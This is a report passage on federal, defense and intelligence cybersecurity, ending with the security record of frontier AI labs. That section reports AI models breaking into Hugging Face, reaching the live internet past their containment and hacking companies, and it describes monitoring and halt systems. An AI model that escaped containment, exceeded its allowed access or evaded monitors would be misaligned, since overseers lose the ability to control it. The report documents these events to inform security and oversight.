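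The fund's legal authority has also been unreliable. It expired on December 12, 2025, which limited the use of up to $200 million, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *To fix federal IT, we need the Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). Congress then renewed it through September 30, 2026. In *Congress reauthorized the Technology Modernization Fund through the fiscal year*, Posilkin (2026), the fund's acting director, argued for a longer renewal so that repayments could finance new projects. Congress instead gave the fund a short extension in the September stopgap funding bill, which also extended the program behind the EINSTEIN sensors and a law on sharing information about cyber threats, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). The fund was meant to free agencies from the budget calendar, but its authority to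 make new investments runs out on December 11, the same day as the government's funding.

### DOGE's access to agency systems

Security controls usually depend on someone being able to refuse a request for access. In January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to modernize federal technology and make government more efficient. His order required agency heads to give it full and prompt access to all unclassified records and IT systems.

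The Treasury bureau that makes most federal payments is the best-documented case. GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) found that one DOGE employee had access to three payment systems. FedScoop reported that the bureau mistakenly gave that employee temporary power to create, change and delete data in one of them, although GAO found no sign that any data had changed. A DOGE staff member also sent another agency an unencrypted file with personal information on 350 people. The bureau had not fully applied its own controls for users with such broad access, and by September 2026 it had carried out none of GAO's six recommendations.

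GAO learned much less about six other agencies. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on September 29 after 18 months of work, gives this account of what they supplied:

| Agency | Which systems DOGE could use | Whether controls were in place |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Partial answer | Limited records |
| Education Department | Partial answer | Limited records |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Partial answer | Limited records |
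| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Partial answer | No answer |
| Small Business Administration | No answer | No answer |
| VA | No answer | No answer |

The first four agencies reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, some holding personal information. GAO could not establish whether team members could change the data or only read it. Some gaps in the records were small. Education, for example, supplied signed security rules for five of its six team members but ignored repeated requests for the sixth.

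The agencies gave several reasons for not fully cooperating with the audit, as Bracken (2026) reported in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration argued that GAO lacked legal authority to audit at the request of a committee's senior minority member. Three other agencies cited lawsuits or the nature of the information. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau complained that the requests were unduly burdensome and showed a misunderstanding of how the executive branch manages its staff.

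The administration can also point out that the president authorized the access and that VA's secretary said his team's purpose was to review contracts for waste, which requires seeing them. Democrats requested the audit. A missing training record doesn't prove that anyone misused data.

GAO answered that the law clearly entitles it to the information and that it has routinely obtained the same kind of information from these and other agencies in past cybersecurity audits. That is a strong reply to the objections about burden and confidentiality. The refusals fit a wider pattern. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026) reported that GAO's leaders had told staff of "significant access issues" since Trump returned to office and named OMB among the least cooperative agencies.

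In a report to Congress on April 14, 2025, a whistleblower at the National Labor Relations Board alleged that DOGE staff had arrived in March, entered the board's case systems and taken data. GAO found no evidence that DOGE staff used the systems it reviewed between April 16 and July 25, but that period began after the alleged theft. The board's inspector general is investigating the earlier period.

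Modern controls offer limited protection against a team with this kind of backing, because they enforce whatever access policy an agency's leaders choose. If a leader approves an account, its owner passes the card login, the device check and the other zero trust tests. The agency can still limit what the account can do, record its activity and let outside auditors examine the records. The limits failed at least once at Treasury, and the auditors could not see enough at the six agencies to judge.

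### The June 2026 order on AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, as officials worried about how quickly new AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos could find flaws in computer networks. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text. These are its main tasks for cyber defense:

| Task | Responsible | Due |
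|---|---|---|
| Issue directives to speed up the defense of civilian systems | CISA | July 2 |
| Expand services that provide AI tools for defense, and help agencies get access to advanced models | CISA | July 2 |
| Give priority to defending military and national security systems | Defense Department and a committee on national security systems | July 2 |
| Set up a clearinghouse with industry to find flaws and coordinate patches | Treasury | July 2 |
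| Expand cybersecurity hiring through the Tech Force | OPM | August 1 |
| Design a secret test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary system for early government access | Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA | August 1 |

Under the voluntary system, companies could give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Washington Technology reported that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* presents the voluntary approach as a way to improve security without burdening companies.

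CISA met the first deadline easily. It issued its new patching directive on June 10, eight days after the order, according to PYMNTS's *CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push* (2026). The directive is so detailed that CISA must have been working on it well before Trump signed the order. The directive is a response to AI, but agencies don't have to use AI to comply. They must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, by whatever means they have.

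There is little public evidence that agencies are using AI for defense under the order. None of the four investments the modernization fund announced at the end of September is mainly for cyber defense. They include $17.3 million for AI agents at the State Department, but those agents will help with tasks such as help-desk requests and research. *From Policy to Practice*, a survey of 275 federal IT and security leaders by Market Connections and GovExec, found that only 11 percent had fully integrated AI into their zero trust designs. That figure comes from a promotional page and concerns how agencies control AI, so it is weak evidence of whether they use AI to defend themselves.

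The order's short deadlines apply mostly to central offices, which must write directives, design tests or start programs. It sets no deadline for any agency to have an AI tool finding or fixing flaws on its network. It also gives agencies no new money and requires no published scores. Judging by earlier orders, the central offices will probably produce their documents long before most agencies have working tools. The patching directive is a better test of speed because, from December 7, an agency will either meet or miss a three-day deadline for fixing a given flaw.

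## Defense, intelligence and nuclear weapons networks

A state-run AI project would probably use the kind of networks that the military, intelligence agencies and nuclear weapons laboratories rely on, and the civilian record applies only partly to those networks. The Defense Department got its staff to log in with smart cards almost nine years before civilian agencies did. But at the last public count it had finished only 14 percent of the first stage of its zero trust program. The CIA lost its hacking tools from a network with no user monitoring, where staff shared administrator passwords.

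### Smart card login in 2006

The Defense Department began its smart card program in 2001, according to eWeek's *Being Smart-Card Wiser* (2006). Department policy soon required staff to log in with the card, but the rule had little force for about five years. Carlson wrote in *Pentagon Sets the Stage for Advanced Smart-Card Use* (2006) that staff "really have to do it" now that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had backed the policy. Route Fifty's *Army mandates PKI log-on for access to NIPRnet* (2006) reported that, around the start of 2006, a joint task force for the military's networks gave every service and agency until July 31 to set up card login. The Army told its users they would need the card and a PIN to get onto the main unclassified network.

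National Guard and reserve units that couldn't support the cards wanted to keep reading email through a web page. The task force's commander, Lieutenant General Charles Croom, refused to relax the restrictions and required a three-star general's approval for any use of the web email software, according to FCW's *CAC use nearly halves DOD network intrusions, Croom says* (2007). Some people kept their passwords. *Smart card logon soon required* (Haynes, 2006), a notice from an Air Force base, listed administrators among those who would need waivers.

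Croom said that by January 2007 the Defense Department's access cards covered 91 percent of users on its unclassified networks. That figure seems to count people who had a card, whether or not they logged in with it. Somewhat later, when the department had issued 12 million cards, Government Technology reported that 92 percent of eligible users were logging in with them. Civilian agencies began issuing their own cards only in October 2006, and their use of strong authentication did not reach 81 percent until November 2015.

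The military otherwise moved much as the civilian agencies did. Both spent years issuing identity cards under a weakly enforced rule, then acted quickly once someone with authority set a short deadline. The main difference is that the military set its deadline in 2006, while the White House waited until after the OPM breach to set one for civilian agencies.

Croom credited the card requirement with a 46 percent fall in successful intrusions over the previous year. The requirement plausibly reduced intrusions, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Croom gave the figure in a speech without explaining how his staff had counted, and he was responsible for the program. The July deadline fell about halfway through that year. The department had also trained its staff to recognize targeted phishing emails, and Croom credited that training with a 30 percent drop in successful attacks of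 that type. The count can also include only the intrusions that someone noticed.

### The Pentagon's zero trust program

In December 2021, seven months after President Biden's order to civilian agencies, Congress ordered the Defense Department to develop a zero trust strategy. The department published the strategy in October 2022 and divided the work into 152 activities. The military services, commands and defense agencies must complete 91 "target level" activities by September 30, 2027, the end of the fiscal year. The other 61, called "advanced level", are not due until fiscal 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025).

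The activities are fairly specific. One that the DoD CIO lists at the target level requires the department to agree on a common set of facts about each user, such as their role, which applications then use to decide what the user may see or do.

*'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (Lopez, 2025), a February 2025 article by the Defense Department's news service, reported that 58 components had completed 14 percent of the target-level zero trust activities. This often-quoted figure comes from the Pentagon's own zero trust office. Colonel Gary Kipe, the office's chief of staff, said the department was doing well but "not anywhere close to being done". The Pentagon does not seem to have published a newer figure for the whole department.

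In the 28 months after the strategy came out, the department completed about half a percentage point a month. To finish on time, it had to average about 2.8 points a month from February 2025, more than five times its earlier pace. The comparison is a little unfair because much of the early work on such a program is planning and buying, and one shared tool can complete the same activity for many components at once.

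However, two of the most important shared tools were late. Kipe said the department lacked an identity system that could check users across all its components, as well as automatic labeling of sensitive data. He hoped to have both by the end of fiscal 2025, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025) reported. In November 2026, more than 13 months after that date, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the military's shared networks, was still looking for a company to build a prototype of a department-wide identity system. Mitchell's *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (2026) reported that DISA called such a system "the critical first layer" of the zero trust design. Components have their own identity tools, but the department had less than eleven months left to meet its zero trust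 deadline.

DISA's own zero trust system, Thunderdome, passed 152 exercises in April 2025, two years ahead of the deadline, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Pentagon’s 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms*. This shows that the design can work, but not that most components use it. By March 2026, DISA also had permission to speed up the move to zero trust at the many defense agencies outside the military services and combatant commands, an official at one of those agencies said, as reported by MeriTalk. Randy Resnick, who led the zero trust office, had said in September 2025 that components would need "every bit" of their remaining 24 months, according to Defense One's *Pentagon preps for end-of-year, zero trust blitz* (2025). After buying the tools, components still had to wait for deliveries, build infrastructure and move their users and data.

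The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance* (2025) examined planning at 11 of 45 components and found that seven had plans with everything Congress required. The National Guard Bureau and two defense agencies had submitted incomplete plans, and the department's legal services agency had submitted none. One reason officials gave was that they first had to identify all their IT equipment. Civilian agencies have also struggled with their inventories.

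The table sets the two programs side by side.

| | Civilian agencies | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | May 2021, by the president | December 2021, by Congress |
| First main deadline | September 30, 2024 | September 30, 2027 |
| Latest overall score | "High 90 percent range" at the largest agencies, September 2024 | 14% of target-level activities, February 2025 |
| Audit of plans | 5 of 22 addressed all the guidance checked, 2026 | 7 of 11 had all required elements, 2025 |

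The scores make the military look far worse than it probably is. The civilian score almost certainly included unfinished work, while the Pentagon's counted completed activities on a longer list. The audits of military and civilian plans also used different requirements. The deadlines are easier to compare. The military gave itself three more years than civilian agencies had, though for a more demanding set of goals.

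The 2027 deadline also leaves out some of the most important networks. It covers unclassified and secret systems. The office that oversees the intelligence agencies is responsible for zero trust on the main top-secret network, and there is no comparable public score for that work. The Pentagon has provisional dates of fiscal 2030 and 2033 for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as power and water supplies. In December 2025 it was still working out dates for weapons.

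Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, reported that the breach could put a large amount of tactical, personnel and logistics data at risk. It may provide a public test of the program if the Air Force discloses how far the hackers got.

### Nuclear weapons sites and other weapons

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, but contractors run its laboratories and factories. For *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), GAO reviewed documents and interviewed staff to check whether NNSA and its seven site contractors followed six basic management practices: assigning responsibility for risk, having a risk strategy, keeping policies up to date, assessing risks across the organization, identifying controls that several systems can share, and planning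 continuous monitoring.

| Type of system | Examples | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional IT | Computers for designing weapons | NNSA fully carried out 4 of 6 practices; the contractors, 3 of 6 |
| Operational technology | Factory machines and building controls | NNSA fully carried out none |
| Nuclear weapons IT | Electronics in weapons or in contact with them | NNSA had acted on most, but had no strategy for cyber risk |

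The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) did best at adopting cybersecurity practices for ordinary computers and worst for factory equipment, partly because it hadn't worked out what resources the equipment would need. Its contractors were supposed to check their subcontractors' security, but three of the seven contractors did not think their contracts required it.

These findings concern management, so they don't show whether an intruder could have stolen a weapon design. A missing section in a monitoring strategy is a much smaller problem than an unmonitored network. But NNSA also lacked some basic information. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) reported that NNSA was still trying to draw up an inventory and had only begun to assess the risks to particular weapons and machines.

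NNSA agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations, but GAO reported that by May 2023, eight months after the audit, it had not fully carried out any of them. GAO has since closed all nine, citing steps that NNSA took up to September 2024. NNSA did better than the civilian agencies in the logging audit, where all 19 recommendations were still open after more than two years, but its task was easier. GAO closed most of the NNSA recommendations after seeing new directives, plans and guidance, while the civilian agencies had to collect and store huge numbers of logs. One of the documents NNSA issued in September 2024 replaced a basic security directive from 2017.

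GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) criticized the Defense Department for being late to prioritize weapons security. The department had concentrated on networks and office systems, and GAO wrote that it probably had "an entire generation of systems" designed without enough attention to security (quoted in Axios, *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems*, 2018). GAO thought the known flaws were a small part of the total because testers had not examined every weapon.

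The Defense Department's inspector general found in 2025 that the department had still not written zero trust policies for weapons, although Congress had required them. Officials said they first had to find out what would work. Their caution is reasonable, because a control that locks out a suspicious user could be dangerous on a weapon in combat. The department's business software, such as pay and supply systems, doesn't pose that danger and was further along. GAO found in June 2025 that 20 of 24 major business programs had at least planned for zero trust.

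### The CIA's stolen hacking tools

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) is the most candid public account of security inside an intelligence agency. This internal review examined what it called the largest data loss in the agency's history and concluded that an employee had copied files in spring 2016 from the network where the CIA developed hacking tools. The agency learned of this about a year later, in March 2017, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the files.

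The reviewers found these weaknesses on the network:

- Nobody monitored what users did, and the servers kept poor records.
- Users shared administrator passwords.
- There were no effective controls on removable media, such as portable drives.
- Most of the sensitive hacking tools were not walled off from staff who had no need for them.
- Old data stayed available to users indefinitely.

Without proper records, the reviewers could say only that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. They added that the CIA might still not have known about the theft if the thief had given the files to a foreign government and nobody had published them.

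The network had nevertheless passed its official security review and met every agency requirement in force at the time. Civilian auditors have found similar gaps between compliance and security, but here the requirements were inadequate, because the CIA did not require user monitoring on this type of network.

By its own account, the CIA had been an early leader in securing its main office network. But it let operational units build and run separate systems so they could work faster, and no single officer had the power to make sure that all of them were secure. The unit that made the hacking tools put building them ahead of protecting them. One better-protected folder, which held the finished versions of the tools, was probably not stolen, though the reviewers had only moderate confidence in this. They thought its size, several terabytes, may also have made it harder to take.

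A smart card would have done little to stop this theft, since the thief was an employee. Separating the tools and controlling portable drives might have limited it, and monitoring might have revealed it much sooner.

The review is nine years old, and the CIA may have fixed all of these problems since. But it is unusually strong evidence about the CIA's security in 2016, because the reviewers were writing for the agency's own leaders and had little reason to exaggerate its failures.

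### What NSPM-12 changed

President Trump replaced the rules for national security systems in June 2026 with a memorandum known as NSPM-12. NSPM-12 withdrew a 2022 memorandum by President Biden and the 1990 directive that had set the basic policy. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* contains the full text.

The new policy divides authority between two bodies. The Committee on National Security Systems sets the standing rules, and agencies must obey its directives. Its four members represent the Defense Department, the director of national intelligence, OMB and the National Security Agency (NSA), and a National Security Council official chairs it. If the committee reasonably suspects a threat, it can order an agency to take any lawful action to protect a system. NIST standards, which civilian agencies already use, become the minimum unless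 the committee decides otherwise.

The NSA director, acting as "national manager", can issue emergency directives when there is a substantial threat or when intelligence shows that an adversary can attack and intends to. The director also sets rules for encryption, assesses security across the government and helps define how to measure it.

The NSA director has lost some independence. The NSA had been issuing standing orders under the 2022 memorandum, much as CISA does for civilian networks. NSPM-12 required the committee to decide which of these orders to convert into its own directives, after which the NSA had to withdraw the originals. The NSA still has one vote in four on those directives, and it supplies the committee's permanent staff.

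The memorandum set a tight schedule, counted from the day of signing:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Revise the committee's operating procedures |
| 60 days | Publish a roadmap for the next calendar year; recommend new rules for reporting incidents |
| 90 days | Decide which NSA orders to keep; review all existing committee policies; report on cloud services for classified work at civilian agencies |
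| 120 days | Ask cloud companies for recommended secure settings |

All of these dates had passed by the end of October 2026, but it is not publicly known whether the committee and the NSA met them. As with earlier civilian orders, the early deadlines are mostly for documents that central offices must produce. Each agency must also keep an inventory of its national security systems and update it every year, but the minimum requirement is only a count of systems, which would not help an agency find a server it had forgotten.

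The committee may have more power in practice than CISA does, because the defense secretary and the intelligence director sit on it and oversee most of the agencies concerned. But the memorandum provides no new money and sets no specific penalties. It also bars any measure that would impede military or intelligence activities. Some exception of this kind is necessary so that security updates don't interrupt combat, but units could also use it to avoid ordinary safeguards. The CIA's reviewersblamed the loss of the agency's hacking tools partly on units that had avoided such safeguards by citing the needs of their mission.

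### The NSA outage of November 2026

On November 17, 2026, NSANet, the NSA's internal network for classified communication, began to fail. The agency staggered arrivals at its headquarters because logins strained the system most, and by evening it had closed the campus to most employees, according to *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026). The disruption lasted three days.

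The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the disruption of the NSA's internal network to security patches for PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The patching "caused some of these systems to not come back up", he said in remarks quoted in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). He also said there were no signs of a cyberattack, according to *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (ABC News, 2026). Unnamed sources told Matishak that the outage had not harmed intelligence work. The NSA did not respond to Matishak's requests for comment, so there is little independent evidence to confirm or contradict these accounts.

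The outage shows that classified networks run some of the same software as other networks and need the same fixes. It is poor evidence that the NSA is careless, because only an agency that installs patches can have this problem. It also shows the risk of patching in a hurry. A team can first test a patch on a spare copy of a system, but a deadline like CISA's three days leaves little time for that. CISA's deadlines don't apply to the NSA, and nobody has said publicly how quickly the agency was trying to install the patches.

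### How secrecy limits the evidence

Secrecy makes it hard for the public to see failures in these networks. The public learned of the CIA's loss because the stolen material went to WikiLeaks, and it can read parts of the internal review only because prosecutors used the document as evidence in court. Senator Ron Wyden then obtained a redacted copy from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. The inspector general's zero trust audit is public but partly redacted.

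Secrecy also hides successes. An agency that catches a spy on a classified network has good reason to keep quiet, since an announcement would reveal the detection method to the spy's government. The cases that become public are therefore mostly failures too large to conceal, and outsiders cannot tell how typical they are.

There is little public basis for assuming that classified networks are either safer or less safe than they look. The strongest public evidence of fast adoption is the smart card order, which is twenty years old and applied to an unclassified network. Top-secret networks have no public adoption figures that can be compared with the civilian ones. Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, but a single percentage for the whole department reveals very little, and the Pentagon published one in February 2025.

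## The security record of frontier AI labs

A state-run AI project would hold the same kind of secrets as a frontier lab and attract the same spies, so it is fairer to compare it with the labs than with the average company. The leading labs have promised to guard their models closely, and in 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important training to fix security problems. But labs mostly decide what the public learns about their security, and no outsider seems to have published a test of whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a leading model.

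### RAND's five security levels

A thief would most want a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Google reportedly spent nearly $200 million training its Gemini Ultra model, but anyone who copied the weights could run the model cheaply and without Google's safeguards.

The usual scale for rating how well AI model weights are protected comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024). The paper draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, including unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. It defines five levels of security by the strongest attackers that a system could probably stop.

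| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; access logs; fairly regular software updates |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; security keys for sensitive work; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defense |
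| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; weights encrypted even while in use; four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND borrowed part of its scale from the government. Level 1 requires the lowest stage of CISA's zero trust model, and level 4 requires the highest. Level 5 requires protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence. Such protection does not guarantee security. RAND's examples of severe breaches at organizations that had invested heavily in security include the CIA's loss of its hacking tools.

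The limit on outbound data is the measure most specific to AI. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes. If they fill two, and the hardware lets only one megabyte leave each second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them over the network, which gives the lab's staff time to notice. A model's text output is far smaller, so in principle customers could still use the model normally. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and inexpensive, while others thought they would badly disrupt legitimate work without stopping thieves.

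The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some believed that the measures in level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a lab must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. The upper levels are therefore a rough guide to what might work, and nobody has shown that a lab at level 5 would be safe.

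RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that reaching this top security level would probably take help from the national security community. One difficulty is that a lab sells access to its models over the internet, so it cannot keep every copy on an isolated network. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, first author of the RAND study, proposed a national program to solve such problems. The work is still at an early stage, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets detailed requirements for AI data centers, reached only its first revision in May 2026.

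### Where the labs stand

The leading labs don't publish a RAND level for themselves. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights published by the research organization FAR.AI, noted this before giving the speaker's personal estimate. The speaker said labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, though this was becoming rarer. A lab that does this fails level 2.

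Anthropic gave the clearest account of its target in May 2025, when it introduced stricter security for its Claude Opus 4 model. It reported more than 100 security controls and aimed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programs that target Anthropic specifically. This target seems somewhat below RAND's level 3, which covers insiders, and clearly below level 4. Anthropic may have gone further since.

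Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, tied its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* to RAND's scale. The framework recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. These are recommendations for models that reach those abilities, so they don't show what security Google has in place. Google DeepMind also argued that strong security at one lab does much less good if other labs don't follow.

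OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, bases its requirements on a model's capability rather than on RAND's levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends the safeguards, management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Managers at federal agencies also accept the risks of their own systems, but an inspector general then checks their work.

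### What the labs have promised

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets European and Californian rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI encrypts its weights, requires multifactor login and approval by more than one person, and restricts outbound traffic. Anthropic announced similar controls in 2025. The table shows which of these claims outsiders have publicly checked.

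| Control | What the lab has reported | Public check by an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Anthropic and OpenAI: more than one person must approve it | None known |
| Login | OpenAI: multifactor login | General certification only |
| Outbound data | Anthropic: limits on how fast data can leave; OpenAI: restricted traffic | None known |
| Monitoring of models | OpenAI: required for training and testing with tools on its more capable models | Assessments began in November 2026 |
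| Security level | Google DeepMind: recommended RAND levels for each capability | None known |

OpenAI's ISO 27001 and SOC 2 certifications involve outside auditors. Both are common in the software industry and mostly concern whether a company runs a sound security program. Like an inspector general's rating of an agency, they are weak evidence that a company could stop a capable spy.

### Known failures

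The public list of security failures at AI companies is short. These are the main ones:

| When | Company | What happened | How it became public | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google | Engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files about its AI chips and data centers to a personal account | Criminal charges, March 2024 | A jury convicted him in January 2026 |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | A hacker got into an internal staff forum and took details of its AI designs | *New York Times*, July 2024 | No known misuse |
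| March 2023 | Meta | The weights of its LLaMA model leaked after it shared them with researchers | They appeared online | Meta could not get them back |
| January 2024 | Mistral | A version of one of its models leaked; Mistral blamed a customer's employee | It appeared online | Mistral could not get it back |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | An intruder at Mixpanel, a supplier, took names and email addresses of some OpenAI customers | OpenAI announced it that month | OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel |
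| March 2026 | Anthropic | A packaging mistake published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool | Outsiders found the code | Competitors could study the code |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Both companies published accounts | OpenAI paused some training in August |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | A research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI reported it within about a week | An 11-day pause |

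OpenAI's 2023 breach is the clearest case of late disclosure. The company told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual. The *New York Times* revealed the breach about 15 months later. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, warned the board in a memo that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disagreed with his account of its security. Unlike OPM, OpenAI had no inspector general to investigate and publish a finding.

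In none of these cases is a foreign state known to have stolen a leading lab's most capable model, but such a theft might stay secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The Google case and OpenAI's 2023 breach involved designs rather than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal techniques for improving AI systems. An employee can pass on some of these techniques in a short conversation, and a visitor may learn one by glancing at a screen. Limiting outbound data protects terabytes of weights well but does almost nothing to protect an idea that fits in an email. A lab could therefore reach RAND's level 4 for its weights and still lose much of what would make its next model better.

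### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

RAND's security levels are meant to prevent theft. In 2026 OpenAI also had trouble containing its own models. Many of the same protections help with both problems, including separate networks, limited privileges, good logs and someone who can stop an intrusion quickly.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from working in any research run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI had concluded on August 7 that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability.

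The changes OpenAI described look much like the practices that federal agencies have been told to adopt:

- It required stronger isolation for any task that runs code written by a model.
- It separated riskier tasks from the internet, so that one breach should not open a path to other networks.
- It cut back standing privileges, meaning access that an account keeps even when it doesn't need it.
- It improved how it collects and monitors security logs.

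OpenAI also admitted that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the uses it thought riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. Federal agencies have often had the same problem of incomplete coverage in their logs and device inventories. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that the new rules also cover software that could be compromised while it processes a model's output.

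OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. The system examines a model's actions and, where available, its written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cited research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this reasoning does not always reflect what a model is trying to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce that risk.

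On September 20, thirty-three days after OpenAI described these changes, another model got past its restrictions. The model, which was in training, was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quoted OpenAI's admission that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's mechanism for stopping the model had also failed.

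OpenAI resumed work on October 1 after fixing the gap and testing its defenses again. Several changes followed:

- On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration.
- In October, as Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported, OpenAI ended live internet access during that training.
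- In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks every research task in which a model produces output. It can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and it also halts output if the system itself fails.

The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to act. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a model could keep working for about an hour. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI now automatically pauses a model that reaches the live internet. OpenAI also constantly uses its strongest models to search for ways out of its own systems, and it acknowledges that a more capable model might still find one.

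OpenAI responded quickly by federal standards. Within two months of the September incident, it had ended live internet access in frontier training and built a way to stop any research run, whereas the Department of Veterans Affairs left two high-risk flaws open for at least 17 months. But the department has to keep hospitals running, while OpenAI owns its research systems and can switch them off if it accepts a delay. The quick response is also little evidence of the quality of OpenAI's earlier defenses, which failed twice in about three months.

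Other labs have had similar trouble. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* listed related news from 2026, including Anthropic's statement that its Claude model had hacked three companies. OpenAI has published more about its failures than most labs have, so its longer list of known failures doesn't show that it is the least secure.

### Comparing labs with agencies

Federal agencies reported 32,211 security incidents in fiscal 2023, and the table above lists eight at AI companies over about four years. The two figures can't usefully be compared because agencies must report even minor incidents, while the public learns of a lab's incidents when the lab announces them, a journalist finds out, prosecutors bring charges or the stolen material appears online.

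| | Large civilian agencies | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly security evaluation | Required by FISMA | No equivalent public evaluation |
| Audits of one practice across many organizations | GAO publishes them | None |
| Incident counts | Published for the whole government | No comparable count |
| Who can limit the auditors | Agencies sometimes refuse to cooperate | The lab sets the access and can redact findings |

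A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to report certain incidents to the state. Theft of the weights counts as one of these incidents only if it leads to death or injury, so this rule would not require a lab to report that a spy had stolen its best model if no one was hurt.

Nobody outside the labs has the evidence to know what GAO would find if it audited them as it audits agencies. It would probably find missing logs, incomplete inventories and late patches there too, but it might find fewer because labs are newer, pay security engineers more and have less old software.

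### The embedded evaluators

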